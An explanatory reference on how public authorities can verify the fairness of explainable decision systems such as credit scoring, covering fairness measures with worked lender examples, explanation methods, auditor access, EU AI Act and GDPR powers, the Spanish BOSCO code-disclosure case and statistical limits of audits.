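# How public authorities can verify that an explainable decision system is fair

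## What an explainable decision system is and what an auditor would check

An explainable decision system automatically decides or scores cases about people and gives reasons that people can read. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and benefit offices to pick claims for a fraud check. Many run on a statistical model fitted to past cases. Such a model can be far too complicated for anyone to follow by reading it, so the system gives reasons to make up for this.

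An audit is a systematic, independent check against standards fixed in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. A system is transparent if information about it is available, explainable if people can understand how it reaches its decisions, and auditable if an outsider can test it against a standard, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. An authority can learn a good deal about an opaque model just from records of its decisions. A system can also produce fluent reasons for every decision without providing anything an outsider can test.

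### A lender and its five parts

A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B (men and women, for example). It approves 500 from group A and 450 from group B. The decision system that produced these results has five parts.

The data are records of earlier loans, including who repaid, and the details each new applicant provides. The lender has fitted a model to the old records. The model uses a new applicant's details to calculate a score, in this case an estimate of the chance that the applicant will repay. The lender's threshold for approval is a score of 0.60. A human reviewer looks at some of the cases and can overrule the decision. The explanation is a letter giving the reasons for a refusal.

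The threshold is a business choice. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that the best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. A lender that fears defaults more than lost customers will set it higher and approve fewer people with the same model. Reviewers also affect the outcome. Suppose they overturned 40 refusals in group A and none in group B. If the model alone approved 460 people in group A and 450 in group B, the reviewers account for 40 of the 50 extra approvals in group A. An auditor has to decide whether to measure the model alone or the whole decision process, and the rules do not always specify which. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that New York City's rules on bias audits of hiring tools leave this question open.

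### Measuring fairness between groups

The simplest measures compare approval rates. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

gap = P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B) = 0.50 − 0.45 = 0.05

The two rates differ by 5 percentage points. The disparate impact ratio divides the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90. A common warning level, taken from US hiring guidelines, is 0.8, so this lender would pass. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in US finance for *The Fair Lending Model*. They found that lenders use this ratio, under the name "adverse impact ratio", alongside several other measures, with no agreed point at which a disparity triggers further work.

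Both figures have sampling error. If the 2,000 applications are a representative sample of all those the system will handle, the 95% margin on the 5-point gap is about plus or minus 4.4 points, so the true gap could be under 1 point or over 9. With 100 applicants per group, the margin would be about 14 points. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of a model for predicting reoffending that had a true gap of 7 points. With samples of 500 records, a quarter of the estimates identified the wrong group as disadvantaged.

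Approval rates also don't show whether the decisions were right. A lender has equal error rates, which the technical literature calls equalized odds, if it refuses the same share of good payers in both groups and approves the same share of defaulters in both. Suppose 600 applicants in group A and 500 in group B would repay. Two lenders could then have the same approval totals but very different error rates.

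| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay / would default | 600 / 400 | 500 / 500 |
| Even-handed lender: good payers approved | 420 (70%) | 350 (70%) |
| Even-handed lender: defaulters approved | 80 (20%) | 100 (20%) |
| Lopsided lender: good payers approved | 480 (80%) | 300 (60%) |
| Lopsided lender: defaulters approved | 20 (5%) | 150 (30%) |
| Total approved by either lender | 500 | 450 |

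The lopsided lender turns away 20% of the good payers in group A and 40% of those in group B, and the ratio of 0.90 gives no hint of it. The even-handed lender has equal error rates and a 5-point gap all the same. A little algebra shows why. Write p for the share of a group that would repay (its base rate), t for the share of good payers approved and f for the share of defaulters approved. The group's approval rate is pt + (1 − p)f, or f + p(t − f). If t and f are the same in both groups, the gap between them is

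(p for A − p for B) × (t − f) = 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

and it vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if t equals f. In the latter case the lender approves good and bad payers at the same rate, so its model is useless. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach this result for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. Their hypothetical mortgage bank has one group in which 33% repay on time and another in which 10% do, and it satisfies both measures by passing 30% of everybody, regardless of who repays.

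A bank manager might prefer another test: whether the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. The even-handed lender fails it, because 84% repay in group A and 78% in group B. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a similar theorem about scores. Three conditions can hold together only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect: a score means the same thing in both groups, good payers have the same average score in both, and so do defaulters. The conflict became public over COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. As Bargh and colleagues recount, its designers had made it fair in the bank manager's sense, but it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Readers therefore learn little from an auditor's report that a system is "fair" unless the report names the measure.

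In practice the choice often depends on what data exist. Approval rates can be calculated from the decisions alone, but error rates also require the true outcomes, and a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is one reason many legal frameworks rely on approval rates, and Bargh and colleagues urge authorities to look at base rates before relying on approval rates. A compromise is conditional demographic parity, which *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) illustrates with a loan example in which men and women with the same credit score should have the same chance of approval, even if the overall rates differ. But if the score itself is skewed against one group, comparing people within score bands hides the problem.

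### Kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a person can read the model itself. For the lender, it might be a points score that adds 30 points for a steady job, subtracts 15 for each missed payment, and approves applicants who reach 50.

For a more complicated model, the lender has to produce a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method generates after the decision. Some of these methods assign a weight to each feature (item of input), giving explanations such as "Debt lowered your score by 0.15; income raised it by 0.03." SHAP, a widely used example, calculates the weights with a rule from game theory. Suppose the average score is 0.55, and the model's expected score for an applicant is 0.41 given only their debt, 0.59 given only their income, and 0.43 given both. Debt changes the score by −0.14 if it is considered first and by −0.16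 if it is considered after income, so SHAP reports the average, −0.15. The same calculation for income gives +0.03. The two weights add up to −0.12, the difference between the average score of 0.55 and this applicant's 0.43. With more features, SHAP averages over every possible order. LIME, the other well-known method, runs many slightly altered copies of the applicant through the model and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, so its weights describe the model near that applicant and may be wrong elsewhere.

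A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "If your debt had been €3,000 lower, we would have approved the loan." The applicant can act on this, though usually many different changes would have worked and the lender chooses which one to mention.

Finally, a language model can write the reasons, such as "We declined your application because your recent borrowing suggests financial strain." This text is easier to read than a table of weights, but nothing in how the model generates it ensures that it describes the calculation that led to the refusal.

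### Four questions

An authority that faces such a system has four things to find out, and the rest of this reference follows them.

1. Does the explanation match the model?
2. Is the model under examination the one in use?
3. Are outcomes fair across groups?
4. Are the system's aim and inputs justified?

A system can pass one of these checks and fail the others. Suppose the lender publishes its points score, which deducts 20 points from applicants in postcodes where mostly group B lives. The score explains each decision exactly, but the outcomes may still be very unfair. Or suppose the lender approves 500 applicants from one group and 450 from the other, but its letters give debt as the reason for every refusal because customers seldom dispute it. The lender would then pass the check on approval ratios while giving customers made-up explanations.

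Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, describe a less obvious case. Two loan applicants are identical except for their group, and the lender approves both. But the lender's model counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favor of the other. Counting approvals cannot reveal this difference, which will matter when someone with more debt applies.

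The lender could also give the auditor a fair model and use a different one on real applicants, so the auditor's findings would be about a model that isn't used to make decisions. A system can also pass checks on its explanations, identity and outcomes but have an unacceptable aim. For example, the lender's model might predict, accurately and evenly across groups, which applicants will run up the most late fees. A US health-care algorithm had a related problem because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were.

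Deleting the field for sex or ethnic origin does not guarantee that a model ignores those characteristics, because other inputs can serve as proxies. *Classification* explains that a single feature may be only faintly correlated with group membership, but many such features together can predict it well, and a model trained without the field can rebuild it from them. Black and colleagues found that US lenders review inputs one at a time, checking whether each has an intuitive link to creditworthiness and whether it correlates strongly with a protected characteristic. Some keep red, yellow and green lists. This kind of review catches a strong proxy such as postcode, but it can easily miss a group of inputs that seem harmless individually and act as a proxy together.

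### What the auditor can get at

At the lowest level of access, the lender gives the auditor only records of its past decisions, either case by case or as totals per group. Totals can be enough for a finding on outcomes. Zaccour and colleagues cite the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which examined the tax administration's fraud detection in childcare allowance using only tables of past decisions and errors by group. The institute could not query the model, but its analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

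With query access, the auditor can submit cases, including invented ones, and see the outputs. For example, it can send the same application twice with only the sex changed, which is impossible with archived records alone. With internal access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters, code or training data. With access to staff and process, the auditor can use interviews, internal test reports and minutes to learn why the lender set the threshold at 0.60 and what it knew about the consequences. This level of access bears most directly on whether the aim is justified.

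A high-ranking authority can still have limited access to a system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) treats the outside regulator as the typical investigator who sees only inputs and outputs, and who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to see more. A company that deploys someone else's model has an intermediate level of access, with logs but no parameters. If the lender buys its scores from a vendor, it cannot give the authority the model even if it wants to.

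Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that query access falls short in five ways. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. The auditor cannot test components separately, such as a filter in front of the model. Results depend on which queries the auditor chooses, and a developer who knows the test can tune the system to pass it. Explanations inferred from queries alone are often wrong about causes. A failed test also gives little idea of what to repair. More generally, a finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that there is none. Casper and colleagues conclude that rigorous audits need internal access together with documentation, training data and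 the developer's own test results, and that every audit should disclose what access the auditor had.

Much of their evidence comes from image classifiers and large language models, where strange failures on unusual inputs are a central worry. A lender's model with a couple of dozen inputs is smaller. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a practising auditor rejects all five points. The auditor's firm uses every historical record it can obtain, so it sees how the system treated actual people and doesn't have to guess at inputs. The auditor argues that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding the cause is the engineers' job. On this view, if a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its inner reasoning doesn't matter.

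This reply is largely convincing about outcomes. It does little to answer the other three questions, and it relies on the assumption that the records are complete and accurate.

The practical objections to deeper access are trade secrets, privacy and security, and the auditor's limited budget and expertise. Cen and Alur recommend query access as the minimum, with more where the audit's purpose demands it. They argue that training data or a description of the training method cannot replace query access, because the same data and method can produce many different models, whereas an answer to a query is evidence about the model being audited. But they go too far in calling the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice. That holds only if the company answers honestly, and *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) starts from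 the fact that a provider can manipulate an ordinary query-based audit. Limits on budget and expertise are harder to overcome than secrecy, for which Casper and colleagues offer workable solutions: an interface that runs the auditor's tests without releasing the parameters, a secure room on the company's premises, and confidentiality duties like those of financial auditors.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested part of this dispute in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and had an automated auditor, itself a neural network, estimate each one's demographic parity gap from 4 to 100 queries. For all but the smallest auditing networks, more queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 points, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. They then tested whether an auditor could catch a developer who answers a query with the model's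 response to a different applicant. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many queries it had. Detection improved when the auditor could see the raw score, and improved again when it could see the inner layers. These were toy models with five inputs and synthetic data, so the sizes of the effects will not transfer to a real bank. The pattern still makes sense, because an auditor can measure a gap in approvals from enough outputs but can't distinguish a well-chosen false answer from a true one without seeing where it came from.

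### Who does the checking

Several kinds of public authority could examine the lender. Market surveillance bodies police products on sale, which in the European Union now include AI systems. For some high-risk systems, they work alongside notified bodies, which are independent organisations that member states appoint to assess products before they reach the market. Data protection authorities look at how the lender uses personal data, and equality bodies look at discrimination. Financial supervisors can inspect a lender routinely, without a complaint or suspicion, and Black and colleagues found that US lenders worry more about these examinations than about lawsuits. Courts of audit examine public bodies, so they could review a benefit office's fraud model but normally not a private bank's. Ordinary courts hear a case when somebody sues, and they depend largely on evidence that the parties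 produce or that a judge orders them to disclose.

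## What the law allows authorities to see

Each of these bodies can demand only what a statute or a judge allows. In the European Union, the two main laws are the AI Act of 2024 and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. The AI Act treats AI systems much as older laws treat machinery and toys, with inspectors who can demand documents and run tests. The GDPR governs the use of personal data. The AI Act gives authorities more detailed powers, but they can do little with most of them before December 2027, so data protection law matters more for now.

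### Papers first, source code last

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include systems for employment, credit, education and welfare listed in Annex III. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, from the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

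*Article 74*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, covers what a market surveillance authority can demand. For a bank, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. Under Article 74(12), the provider has to give the authority "full access" to its documentation and to the datasets it used to fit, tune and test the model, by remote connection where appropriate. The hypothetical lender would have to hand over its old loan records and its own test results. The supervisor could use these to calculate repayment rates by group and look for proxies. It still wouldn't know which model the lender runs, because the same records can produce many different models.

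Article 74 also gives authorities the general powers of EU product inspectors. They can carry out unannounced inspections, and they can obtain samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. Article 74(5) allows them to use both powers remotely. For a lender, the closest equivalent to undercover sampling would be sending an invented application to the live system. That stretches a rule written for physical goods, but it would directly check whether the model in use behaves like the documented one.

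Source code comes last. Under Article 74(13), the authority has to make a reasoned request and meet two conditions:

1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documentation, or these have proved insufficient.

An authority that opens its investigation by asking for code will therefore probably fail to justify the request. It needs a record of what it tried and why that was not enough. The word "insufficient" means the authority doesn't have to try everything if it can show that documents and tests could never answer its question. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support this kind of argument, because their automated auditor could not detect swapped answers from yes-or-no decisions alone.

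Source code is different from a fitted model. The code may be a few hundred lines that multiply inputs by weights, while the weights, which determine who gets a loan, are stored in a separate file. Annex VII of the Act explicitly allows notified bodies to see trained models and their parameters as a last resort, but Article 74(13) mentions only source code. An authority could argue that the parameters are part of the documentation, or that its general product-inspection powers cover them, but the drafters should have made this clear.

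Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. A provider therefore can't refuse a valid request just because the material is confidential. But the public may learn an authority's conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

### Equality bodies and the people affected

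Under Article 77, an equality body can request any information or documentation that others hold under the Act if it needs this to do its job. It has no inspectors of the kind that Article 74 envisages, but if the documents are not enough to establish whether discrimination took place, it can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system.

Under a 2026 amendment, an equality body's request now goes to the market surveillance authority, which must respond without undue delay and, where necessary, obtain the material from the provider or deployer. The equality body gains a right to machine-readable files, and the authority has a duty to cooperate with it. However, the equality body now depends on how quickly and willingly the authority acts. It keeps its other legal powers, so if national law already lets it question a company directly, it may still do so.

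Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision based on the output of an Annex III system can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions in which a human made the final decision, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions often don't cover. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The deployer writes the explanation, and Article 86 contains no procedure for checking it against the model.

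### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amendment is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. It changed how requests under Article 77 are routed, who may use sensitive data, who supervises some systems, and when the duties for high-risk systems begin.

An auditor can't compare approval rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group. The GDPR generally forbids companies to process data on ethnic origin, religion or health, though not on sex or age. The original AI Act made an exception for providers testing high-risk systems for bias. The new Article 4a extends this exception to deployers and to other AI systems, where the testing is strictly necessary. The company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.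 It must also pseudonymise the records, restrict and log access, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

These conditions protect people's privacy, but they make an outside check harder. An authority that inspects the system two years later may find a report that gives the approval ratio between two ethnic groups as 0.90, but no group labels to recalculate it from. The ban on access by other parties is also in tension with the authority's "full access" to datasets under Article 74(12). For deployers, and for systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it.

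The amendment also made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of certain systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. If a company sells a CV-screening tool that runs on its own language model, the AI Office supervises the company, while national authorities supervise the employers who use the tool. The hypothetical bank is still supervised by its financial supervisor.

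Article 75a, printed in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows AI Office officials to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The Office can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it, and can bring in independent experts and auditors. It can fine a company for misleading answers and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance. It can also order a company to retain data and documents, which helps establish which version of a system made a disputed decision, because a provider can't produce a model it has overwritten.

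The amendment postponed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU legislators said the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

The postponement formally covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, so Articles 74, 77 and 86 have applied since August 2026. But the postponed sections contain the rules that classify a system as high-risk, the requirements it has to meet, and the duties of its provider and deployer. On the most natural reading, the authorities can therefore inspect systems but have almost no applicable requirements to check them against.

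| Power under the AI Act | Who holds it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and datasets, Article 74(12) | Market surveillance authority | In force, but providers don't yet owe the documentation |
| Source code, Article 74(13) | Market surveillance authority | In force, but no authority can meet the first condition yet |
| Files and tests, Article 77 | Equality and other rights bodies | In force, with few files to ask for |
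| Explanation of a decision, Article 86 | The person affected | In force, but of no use against existing high-risk systems |
| Inspections and access orders, Article 75a | AI Office | Usable for the Act's outright bans and transparency duties |
| Sensitive data for bias tests, Article 4a | Providers and deployers | Usable since July 2026 |

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was in service before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 of the amendment extends this exemption to further units of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged scoring product after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. It is debatable whether refitting the same kind of model to newer loan records counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must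 comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed, so a benefit office's current fraud model could avoid these checks until then.

### A standard that leaves the choice of measure open

The Act requires providers to look for bias but doesn't define how much bias is too much. European standards bodies are writing the technical details. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The EU published the first such reference, for a standard on quality management, in October 2026. The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment the same month.

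Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, explains that under the draft a provider identifies the groups at risk, chooses and justifies a fairness measure for each risk, and sets its error tolerances before testing. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile" in the technical documentation. The draft does not prescribe a single measure of fairness, and its drafters acknowledge that a system can't satisfy every measure at once.

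The lopsided lender from the previous section approved 80% of good payers in group A and 60% in group B. It passes if it chooses the disparate impact ratio with a floor of 0.8, because its ratio is 0.90, but it fails if it chooses the approval rate among good payers with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, because the gap is 20 points. The draft, as Napolitano describes it, allows both choices, so the result depends on the lender's justification and on whether anybody challenges it.

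The draft would still help auditors. A provider that has fixed its measure and tolerance in advance can't run ten tests and report only the one it passed. The provider must also show that the system is acceptable. But the draft requires testing only for the data and the system's output, and merely recommends it for real-world outcomes, so a lender could test its scores without ever examining what its human reviewers did with them.

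Napolitano objects that the bias profile stays between providers and authorities, so applicants never learn which measure a company chose. Most developers of Annex III systems also assess their own compliance, without an external audit before release. Both objections are fair, and they mean that a lot depends on the few officials who will read these profiles. A favourable profile doesn't settle a discrimination claim, because equality law applies separately and a court can find unlawful discrimination even in a system that fully complies with the standard.

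### When a score counts as a decision

Data protection authorities already have investigative powers they can use before 2027. Article 58 of the GDPR lets them carry out audits, order a company to provide any information they need, and gain access to its premises and data-processing equipment. The GDPR does not impose the AI Act's two conditions for access to source code. The authority must have a data protection question to investigate, but automated decisions about people raise many such questions.

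The central provision is Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Rijo (2026) describes how it works in *Explaining automated decision-making*. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so the rule still applies if a reviewer approves every score without real scrutiny. Under Article 15, the person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

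Credit scoring used to fall into a gap between these provisions. The German company SCHUFA calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. After a bank refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The bank could not explain the score because it had only bought it.

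The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that people would otherwise have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which didn't have one. Credit bureaus now have to answer for their own scores, which matters to authorities as well as applicants. The hypothetical lender that buys its scores can't show anyone the vendor's model, but the vendor now owes an explanation directly.

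The ruling leaves some room for dispute over whether a bank draws strongly on a score. A bank that refuses 97% of applicants who score below 0.60 seems to do so. If it refuses 70% of them after real review, the answer is less clear, and an authority would need the bank's decision records to settle it.

### What counts as an explanation, and who weighs a trade secret

The same court considered what an explanation must contain in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month based on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked for the logic behind the assessment but still hadn't received a proper answer after years of proceedings.

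The judges held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Providing a complex formula isn't enough, because most people can't use it. A detailed description of every computing step isn't enough either. But it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which this reference calls a counterfactual explanation.

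The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement. A lender that falsely attributes every refusal to debt breaks the law, however clear its letters are. The judges did not specify how an authority should test faithfulness. Because they prefer short, readable explanations, the person who receives one usually can't test it either. "With €3,000 less debt you would have been approved" may be true but omit that a different postcode would also have led to approval.

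Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That authority or court weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the applicant may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision more or less did.

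The most useful part of the judgment for a public authority may be that a company pleading secrecy to a customer has to open its files to the authority, which has investigative powers. The practical weakness is that the authority needs staff who can tell whether the submitted material is complete and describes the system in use. But courts can enforce the duty quickly. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply compliant information.

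### The United Kingdom's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The EU forbids significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, while the UK now permits them subject to safeguards and keeps the stricter approach only for those involving sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

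Article 22A defines an automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the company to tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Article 22D allows ministers to adjust several of these rules by regulation, including what counts as meaningful involvement. A British lender can therefore automate refusals without first showing that a contract, a law or the applicant's consent allows it. The two Court of Justice rulings came too late to bind British courts, though the courts may take them into account.

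Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found the wider legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no single body coordinates their work. The committee especially criticised developers who pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. For example, an employer that buys a screening tool may be legally responsible for decisions that only the vendor could explain.

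The committee, which reported on 14 September 2026, wants a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) lists its main proposals: prior approval for high-risk systems, due diligence by everyone in the supply chain, and a duty on organisations to disclose when and for what purpose they use AI in significant decisions. Prior approval would be a large change, because an authority could refuse a system until it had seen enough information. Under the EU's model, by contrast, most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves, and an authority checks later, if at all.

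None of this is law. The government had two months to respond. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, it made no commitments by the deadline.

### BOSCO: seven years to win access to a public program

The fullest court record of a dispute over source code comes from Spain. It concerns BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. At the time of the judgment, the discount was 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for severely vulnerable ones. Eligibility depends on household income, with higher limits for circumstances such as disability and special rules for large families and some pensioners. When someone applies, the electricity supplier submits their details and BOSCO checks them against tax, social security and other records.

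BOSCO applies rules that people wrote, so it probably isn't an "AI system" under the AI Act. The case depended on Spain's 2013 transparency law, which gives anyone a right to information held by public bodies. The Tribunal Supremo, Spain's supreme court, recounts the history in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025).

On 17 September 2018, Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results, any other documents on how it worked, and the source code of the version in production. The ministry didn't reply. Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, which in February 2019 ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. The council rejected the ministry's security objections because the ministry had barely argued them, but it accepted that copyright protected the code.

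The ministry then handed over two documents, a functional analysis of the program and a set of test cases. In 2019 Civio reported that BOSCO was refusing the discount to eligible widows and asking large families for a form of consent that the rules didn't require. Civio argued that only the code would show whether there were other errors.

The judge at first instance disagreed in December 2021, reasoning that the two documents showed how the system worked and that it worked correctly, and that anyone it wrongly refused could appeal. But the documents could not rule out a mistake in the running code. A functional analysis describes what a program is supposed to do, and test cases cover only the situations that somebody thought to test.

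The government's lawyers cited security and copyright as reasons not to disclose BOSCO's code. A senior IT official from the industry ministry testified that attackers could study the code for "zero-day" flaws, which nobody has yet discovered or patched. They might then reach the connected databases and find out who was disabled or a victim of gender-based violence. Spain's national cryptology centre added that disclosure objectively makes any program's vulnerabilities more severe. On copyright, the ministry feared that others could copy the program without a licence. The lawyers also called BOSCO a mere tool. They argued that a person who disagreed with a refusal should prove that they met the legal criteria, and that it didn't matter whether the program had malfunctioned.

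Civio replied that the regulations gave no official a role in the decision, so BOSCO's code was in effect the rule applied to each applicant. Spanish copyright law exempts legislation and official decisions, and Civio argued that the exemption should cover a program that translates a regulation into code. Failing that, it asked for only the part of the code that makes the decision. Civio lost again on appeal in April 2024.

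On 11 September 2025 the supreme court reversed these rulings and ordered the release of the source code. The judges treated access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce. They held that this right carries particular weight when public bodies automate decisions, especially those about social rights. People need to be able to understand how such a system works so that they can check whether the program follows the law it is meant to apply, and this may sometimes require the source code.

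The transparency law requires any limit on access to be justified and proportionate, and the judges applied that test to both of the government's objections. Copyright was not an absolute bar, especially for a program the administration had made to carry out a public task. Publishing the code carried some security risk, but this didn't justify withholding it completely, and outside scrutiny can also make software safer. The feared harm was mostly hacking, since applicants had little to gain from learning the criteria, which were already public law. The evidence on gaming in other settings needs separate treatment.

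I find the supreme court's view of appeals more convincing than the first judge's. A widow who receives a refusal has no reason to suspect a programming error, and even if she wins an appeal, the program will go on refusing others. But the judgment doesn't give access to every public algorithm, because interests must be weighed in each case. It also rests on a law about public bodies, which gives nobody access to a private bank's model. By the end of 2025 the ministry had still not handed over BOSCO's code.

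## What can be proved about audits in theory

Mathematics partly determines how much an authority can conclude from what courts and statutes let it see. Computer scientists have proved some fairly precise results, mostly about an auditor who can query the model and wants to know its demographic parity gap. These results depend heavily on whether the company can change its model later and whether it answers the auditor honestly.

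### Sampling a model that stays the same

Suppose the hypothetical lender never changes its model and always answers truthfully. The auditor draws n applicants at random from each group and records the decisions. If the approval rates are 50% and 45%, the 95% margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/n + 0.45 × 0.55/n) = 1.96 × √(0.4975/n)

| Cases checked per group | Margin on the gap |
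|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.8 points |
| 500 | ±6.2 points |
| 765 | ±5.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.4 points |
| 4,000 | ±2.2 points |

An auditor who checks 100 cases per group and observes a 5-point gap can't tell which group the lender favours. The auditor needs about 765 cases per group for an observed gap of 5 points to rule out a true gap of zero. Even with that many cases, the auditor will miss a true gap of 5 points about half the time, because the observed gap will come out smaller than 5. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the auditor needs about 1,560 cases per group.

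The formula does not depend on how the model works. The margin is the same for a simple points score and for a neural network with a million parameters, which is why random sampling is so useful to an authority with few technical staff.

Small groups make audits harder than complicated models do. If a group makes up 5% of applicants, a single random sample of all applications would need about 15,300 people to include 765 of its members. Sampling each group separately avoids the need for such a large sample. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) uses this method as a baseline to compare with more sophisticated ones. But if the lender has received only 200 applications from group B, the margin of error can't fall below about 7 points, however many people from group A the auditor checks.

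These margins apply to a sample from a larger stream of applicants. But a court may only want to know how the lender treated last year's 2,000 applicants. If it has all 2,000 decisions, the 5-point gap has no sampling error.

### When the model can change after the audit

A certificate of fairness is supposed to cover future decisions too. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) ask how much it can guarantee if the company is free to replace its model after the audit. In their setting, the auditor picks at most B cases from a fixed population and sees the model's decisions on them. The company may then switch to any other model that makes the same decisions on those cases. These must stay the same because the auditor could resubmit the cases and notice a change.

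Two kinds of reversal would widen the lender's gap: approving someone in group A whom it had refused, and refusing someone in group B whom it had approved. The lender refused 500 people in group A and approved 450 in group B, so N, the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, is 950. Each group has 1,000 members, so each reversal adds a tenth of a point. The auditor can block at most one reversal with each case it checks. If s_max is the size of the larger group, the company can therefore increase the gap by at least

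(N − B)/s_max = (950 − 200)/1,000 = 0.75

After an audit of 200 cases, the gap could still grow by 75 points, from 5 to 80. The auditor would have to check 950 cases to bring this possible increase down to zero. The formula is exact when the groups are equal in size, as they are here. Otherwise, the gap could grow by at least as much as the formula gives, because a reversal in the smaller group changes that group's approval rate by more.

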